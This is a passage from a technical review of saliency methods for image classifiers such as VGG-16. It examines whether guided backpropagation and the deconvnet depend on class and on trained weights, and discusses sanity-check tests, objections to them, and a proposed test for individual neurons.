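Nie and colleagues used the trained VGG-16 to make pictures of the tabby cat for the highest class score and for several others chosen at random. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. The team then chose two class scores at random for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two pictures from each method (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods.

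This is good evidence that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are insensitive to the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) likewise found, in *When Explanations Lie*, nearly identical pictures for the correct class and a random one across 200 images. But a large distance does not show that the gradient marks the right pixels for each class, because the distance was also large in the random VGG-16, where the gradient map was noise.

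This may also explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that even the gradient barely changed from one neuron to another. They compared the pictures by eye, and two noisy pictures that cover the same region can look alike even if few of their pixels match.

Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two pictures hardly changed. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, altered photographs with three methods and found that the pictures from all the established visualisation methods they tried looked the same before and after. The panda is therefore weak evidence that gradient maps reveal misclassifications, although guided backpropagation did not reveal them in either paper.

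Gu and Tresp dispute that guided backpropagation contains no information about the class. They used a VGG-16 retrained on photographs with several labelled objects, and compared the pictures for two classes present in the same photograph. Almost the same pixels were non-zero in both, as Nie and colleagues would expect. But the average brightness differed by up to 80% of the larger value, a difference that disappears when software rescales each picture for display.

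A difference in average brightness doesn't show that two pictures highlight different places, since one could be a dimmer copy of the other. Gu and Tresp's next step is more convincing. They scaled the two pictures to the same total in each colour channel, subtracted one from the other and kept the positive values. On altered photographs, changing the pixels marked by this difference restored the correct classification more often than changing those marked by the other methods. So the values seem to contain some information about the class, but you need at least two pictures to extract it.

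### What partial recovery still shows

More of the photograph disappeared when more convolutions had their trained weights, so the picture contains information about what the trained convolutions pass on. For a trained network, Nie and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. If a dog is visible in the picture and a fence is not, active and exciting paths lead from the dog to the class scores. However, the picture doesn't show whether the network used the dog's patches for "dog" or for "cat".

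If a neuron detects a certain edge, a correct picture should look like that edge in the photograph. But a picture can show the edge just as clearly when the neuron has nothing to do with it. The complete cat from a random network is accurate in a limited sense, since every patch has some paths that raise the score. It is uninformative because every patch also has paths that raise every other score.

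Most of these results are about class scores and need not apply to neurons in lower layers. A class score in VGG-16 combines thousands of neurons through three fully connected layers, so the differences between classes have many chances to average out. A neuron in the second convolution has only a 3 × 3 slice of weights for each feature map below it. If it has learned large positive weights for two of the first layer's filters, its picture consists mainly of copies of those two filters, and another neuron in that layer with different weights gets a different picture. In the first convolution, the picture is the neuron's own filter and contains nothing of the photograph.

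There is also some evidence that pictures for different features can differ in the middle of a network. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) applied guided backpropagation to groups of features in VGG-16, setting the signals for all other features to zero. For photographs of trucks, the pictures showed the cabin for one group, the wheels for another and the container for a third. These are three chosen examples, and features that fire in different places will give different pictures even if the method only copies the photograph at those places. A stricter test would compare two filters that fire at the same position in the same photograph, as Mahendran and Vedaldi did for the last pooling layer.

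## Tests of whether the picture depends on the trained weights and the chosen neuron

If a picture reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In the weight test, they replaced trained weights with random numbers and compared the pictures produced for the same photograph before and after. They either randomised the layers in sequence, from the class scores down, until the whole network was random, or randomised one layer and left the others unchanged.

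The label test trained a new network on the same training images with their labels shuffled. This network could only memorise the labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its pictures look like those from a network trained on the correct labels, the pictures do not depend on what that network learned about the classes.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They measured the similarity of two pictures in four ways:

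- the rank correlation of the pixel values, with their signs;
- the same correlation without the signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows of the two pictures;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two pictures.

They used the last two only for ImageNet. To calibrate the measures, they compared 50 gradient maps with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

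The gradient saliency map changed markedly once the top layers had random weights, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM pictures hardly changed. For an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age, guided backpropagation produced almost indistinguishable pictures from a trained network and one with entirely random weights.

Part of the original result came from a bug, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. It kept the pictures from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers' weights were randomised. When Sixt and colleagues randomised only the last layer of VGG-16, the guided backpropagation picture still stayed the same. So the main finding holds for the higher layers, but the stronger claim that the weights make no difference in any layer does not.

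Adebayo and colleagues compare the insensitive pictures to the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. They show how a convolution can detect edges, using a network that applies a single filter and a ReLU and adds up the results. If the filter is (1, −1) and the pixels are (5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1), the convolution gives (0, 0, 4, 0, 0), so only the third neuron fires. The gradient is (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0), which is nonzero only at the two pixels on either side of the edge. Guided backpropagation gives the same picture because every returning signal is positive.

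### How a backward pass loses the starting signal

Sixt and colleagues found that the deconvnet also fails the weight test, as do several methods that distribute a "relevance" score over the pixels. In their explanation, each layer of an ordinary backward pass multiplies the signal by a matrix, so the picture is C · v, where v selects the class and C is the product of all the layers' matrices. If C maps every v to nearly the same direction, the class can change only the picture's brightness or sign.

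This happens when all the matrices have no negative entries. Suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and start with two signals that have nothing in common:

| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two signals differ only in scale. Negative entries in the matrices can prevent the signals from converging to the same direction. If each layer's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) after three layers, and are still at right angles.

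Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which maps every signal to a multiple of one vector. The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In a simulation with layer sizes like those of VGG-16, seven such matrices were enough to make the output directions identical to within the computer's precision.

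The proof applies to the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that passes down only positive contributions. It does not apply to guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, because their filters keep negative weights and the mask makes the backward pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues describe this as a different kind of failure and cite Nie and colleagues, who showed that guided backpropagation partly copies the photograph.

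They did, however, measure the loss for both methods. They replaced the returning signal at the top of the network with two different sets of random numbers, one at a time, and compared the two signals on their way down. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine similarity rose to at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods, including guided backpropagation and the deconvnet. The exceptions were DeepLift and a version of LRP equivalent to the gradient multiplied by the image.

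In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each position, ignoring how strong the signal was there. The measurement can therefore miss a difference between two pictures that show the same details everywhere but emphasise different objects.

The backward mask alone can make unrelated signals more alike. Once it has removed the negative values, two signals can agree at a position but can no longer have opposite signs. For a deconvnet without switches, with wide layers and random weights, one can calculate the effect. If two signals have cosine similarity c before a mask, they have

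c′ = (√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) · c) / π

after it, and the random filters below preserve this value on average. Two signals that start out unrelated develop as follows:

| Backward masks passed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The similarity would stay near zero in the gradient, which has no backward mask. In guided backpropagation it should rise faster than in the table, because the filters that fire all resemble the same patch of the photograph. The backward signal passes through 15 ReLUs from a class score in VGG-16, but only one from a neuron in the second convolution. The calculation suggests that pictures of neurons in low layers differ from one another far more than pictures of classes do, although trained weights will change the numbers.

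### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a sound method fail a sanity check. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct picture shows that digit. With a random network, a picture that merely copies the input also shows the digit. The two pictures look alike even if the method reflects the network accurately.

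They state the problem in causal terms. The task t determines both how the network trains and which images the test uses, so one has to examine its effect separately. If S(x; M) is the picture of image x for network M, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · P(t | x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x comes from task t. The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks.

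Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. In the other, they split ImageNet classes into two groups and placed a small photograph from each side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation pictures from the trained networks showed the digit or the shape, depending on the network, and the espresso without the baboon, while pictures from random networks showed everything in the image.

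These examples are good evidence that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but not that it depends on the class score. The digit and the shape involved two different networks. The ResNet-18 could learn to ignore baboons in its convolutional layers, whichever class score the backward pass started from. Both findings fit Nie and colleagues' account, in which trained convolutions remove parts of the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld point out that the gradient also passes their revised test, so the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

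Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the weight test scores pictures. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two pictures in a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C₂ is a small constant. If each picture is independent noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to its best possible value. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success in this test may come from its noise rather than its sensitivity to the weights.

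Their other objection is that the layers that keep their trained weights still affect what a faithful picture shows. If these layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful picture must leave that pixel dark in both cases. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP pictures still left out a lake and a lawn. In ResNet-34, the skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. A faithful picture should then change only a little.

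Binder and colleagues also covered parts of photographs with blurred patches 15 pixels wide to check whether each method had identified the regions that mattered. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, the reverse of the ranking in the weight test. The two results are compatible because, in a photograph with one main object, covering that object usually lowers the score of the predicted class, so a picture that outlines it does well even if it would look the same for every other class.

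Other tests of this kind give a different ranking. Sixt and colleagues cite one in which researchers removed the marked pixels and retrained the network. Guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random, and so did integrated gradients, a method that averages true gradients over a series of images. Retraining exposes the network to photographs with patches in them, which it had not seen before, but also lets it learn to use other pixels.

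### Revisions and current use

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) lists several changes that later work has made to the weight test. They affect how researchers process the pictures before comparing them, which task they choose, and how they handle noise, which repeated sampling can reduce. Dropping the signs during processing can hide a change. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients fail the layer-by-layer test without signs and pass it with them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods with unmodified gradients react to random weights, but notes that the amount of noise may depend on how researchers draw those weights.

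Zheng and colleagues also offer one explanation for both guided backpropagation and LRP. At each layer, the products of every active neuron's value and the signal returning to it add up to the inner product of the layer's input and the signal that the layer sends down. Removing negative signals can only increase this sum, so the mask pushes the signal towards the layer's input and, at the first layer, towards the photograph. In the earlier example with the patch (2, 1), the gradient was (0, 0), so its inner product with the patch was 0. Guided backpropagation returned (4, 2), which has an inner product of 10 with the patch.

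A larger inner product does not guarantee a closer resemblance, because the returning signal may also become longer. Zheng and colleagues prove the resemblance for a random network with one hidden layer, assuming only that the filters point in all directions equally often, whereas Nie and colleagues had assumed normally distributed weights. For trained networks, Zheng and colleagues interpret the picture as the part of the input that the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. This reasonably describes what the lower layers pass on, but it doesn't make the picture specific to a class.

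Many researchers still use the weight test much as Adebayo and colleagues did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a new vision transformer from the top layer down, and treats the low similarity between the maps before and after as a sign that they show what the network responds to. Given the objection about noise, low similarity alone is weak support for this. Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in their survey *xAI-CV*, repeat the original rule that a method is unreliable if its map does not change when the weights are randomised. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, count the test among the checks of robustness and argue that researchers still disagree about what saliency maps are for. They distinguish the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", which most evaluations neglect.

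The test is most useful as evidence against a method when only the last layer is randomised. If this changes which class the network predicts but leaves the picture for a class score the same, the picture does not explain that prediction. Objections about the task or noise don't affect this conclusion. Passing the test shows much less, because a picture can change and still be wrong.

### A fair test for neuron pictures

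Randomising the layers above a neuron cannot test whether its picture depends on the trained weights. For a neuron in AlexNet's third convolution, neither the forward pass to the neuron nor the backward pass from it uses the weights from the fourth convolution upwards. If those weights are replaced, every method, even a perfect one, will return the same picture as before.

A useful test has to change the neuron or the layers below it. The cleanest test uses the same photograph and network to compare two strongly firing neurons in the same layer, at the same position but with different filters. The neurons share a receptive field and the masks and switches below them, so any difference between their pictures must come from their own weights. If the pictures are nearly identical, they show what the lower layers passed on at that position, not what either neuron detects.

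One can also randomise the layers below the neuron. This changes the masks and switches as well as the filters, and the neuron may no longer fire. This test checks whether the picture depends on the trained network, but it cannot separate the neuron's contribution from that of those layers. The label test has a similar difficulty, because a neuron in the newly trained network has no counterpart in the old one.

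Noise would distort the comparison of two neurons just as it distorts the weight test. To control for it, one could add a little noise to the photograph and check that the first neuron's picture stays nearly the same, while the second neuron's picture differs clearly from it. One could then test whether this difference is correct by covering the pixels that are bright only in the first neuron's picture. If it is, the first neuron's value should fall more than the second's.

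In the closest existing experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi used a photograph of a house, and changing the starting neuron barely changed the picture. Sixt and colleagues' random signals could serve the same purpose if they started at the neuron's layer instead of the top. The argument that neurons in the lower layers produce distinct pictures still depends mostly on the calculation above and on the small number of weights between such a neuron and the image.

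### The class-swap check

Oramas and colleagues developed a method that selects a few filters for each class and shows them with resampled guided backpropagation. To test it, they made pictures for the predicted class and then for randomly chosen classes, using networks trained on all of ImageNet and on its cats alone. For a photograph of a tabby, the pictures for "tabby" and for other classes highlighted different regions. The pictures for "jaguar" showed only features that the two cats share. They present these results as examples and do not measure how similar the pictures are.

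They defend their use of guided backpropagation against the findings of Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues by saying that they use it only to show where in the photograph the selected features are, not to explain the class. They would replace it if a better method appeared. They add that their pictures also highlight uniform areas when colour distinguishes the classes, so they contain more than edges.

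This defence is sound on the question of class, because the selection of filters alone can explain the result of the swap. The ranking depends on a filter's activity as well as its weight for the class, so a filter can rank highly for "jaguar" in a photograph of a tabby only if it is active there. The selection therefore favours features that the two animals share. Changing the class changes the filters and often the layer, so the pictures would differ even if guided backpropagation only copied the photograph wherever a filter fired.

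The selection also takes its class information from the training labels, not from the network's class scores, and the fit leaves out the last layer. Randomising only that layer would therefore leave the selected filters and the pictures for "tabby" unchanged. The network might then predict another class, and the method would show that class's filters, but not why the network predicted it.

On the flower images, resampled guided backpropagation scored higher than upsampled activation maps when both used the same selection procedure. The activation maps' score comes entirely from the selection and the position of the activity, so the difference gives some idea of what the backward pass adds. It adds sharper outlines, which improve the overlap with the coloured part but don't necessarily contain more information about the class.

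Separating the two contributions would also require scores for randomly chosen filters and for guided backpropagation started directly from the class score. If random filters scored much worse than the selected ones, most of the class information would come from the selection, whereas nearly equal scores would mean that the selection matters little on these images. Even then, checking whether each picture shows its own filter's feature would require comparing the pictures for two selected filters at the same position.
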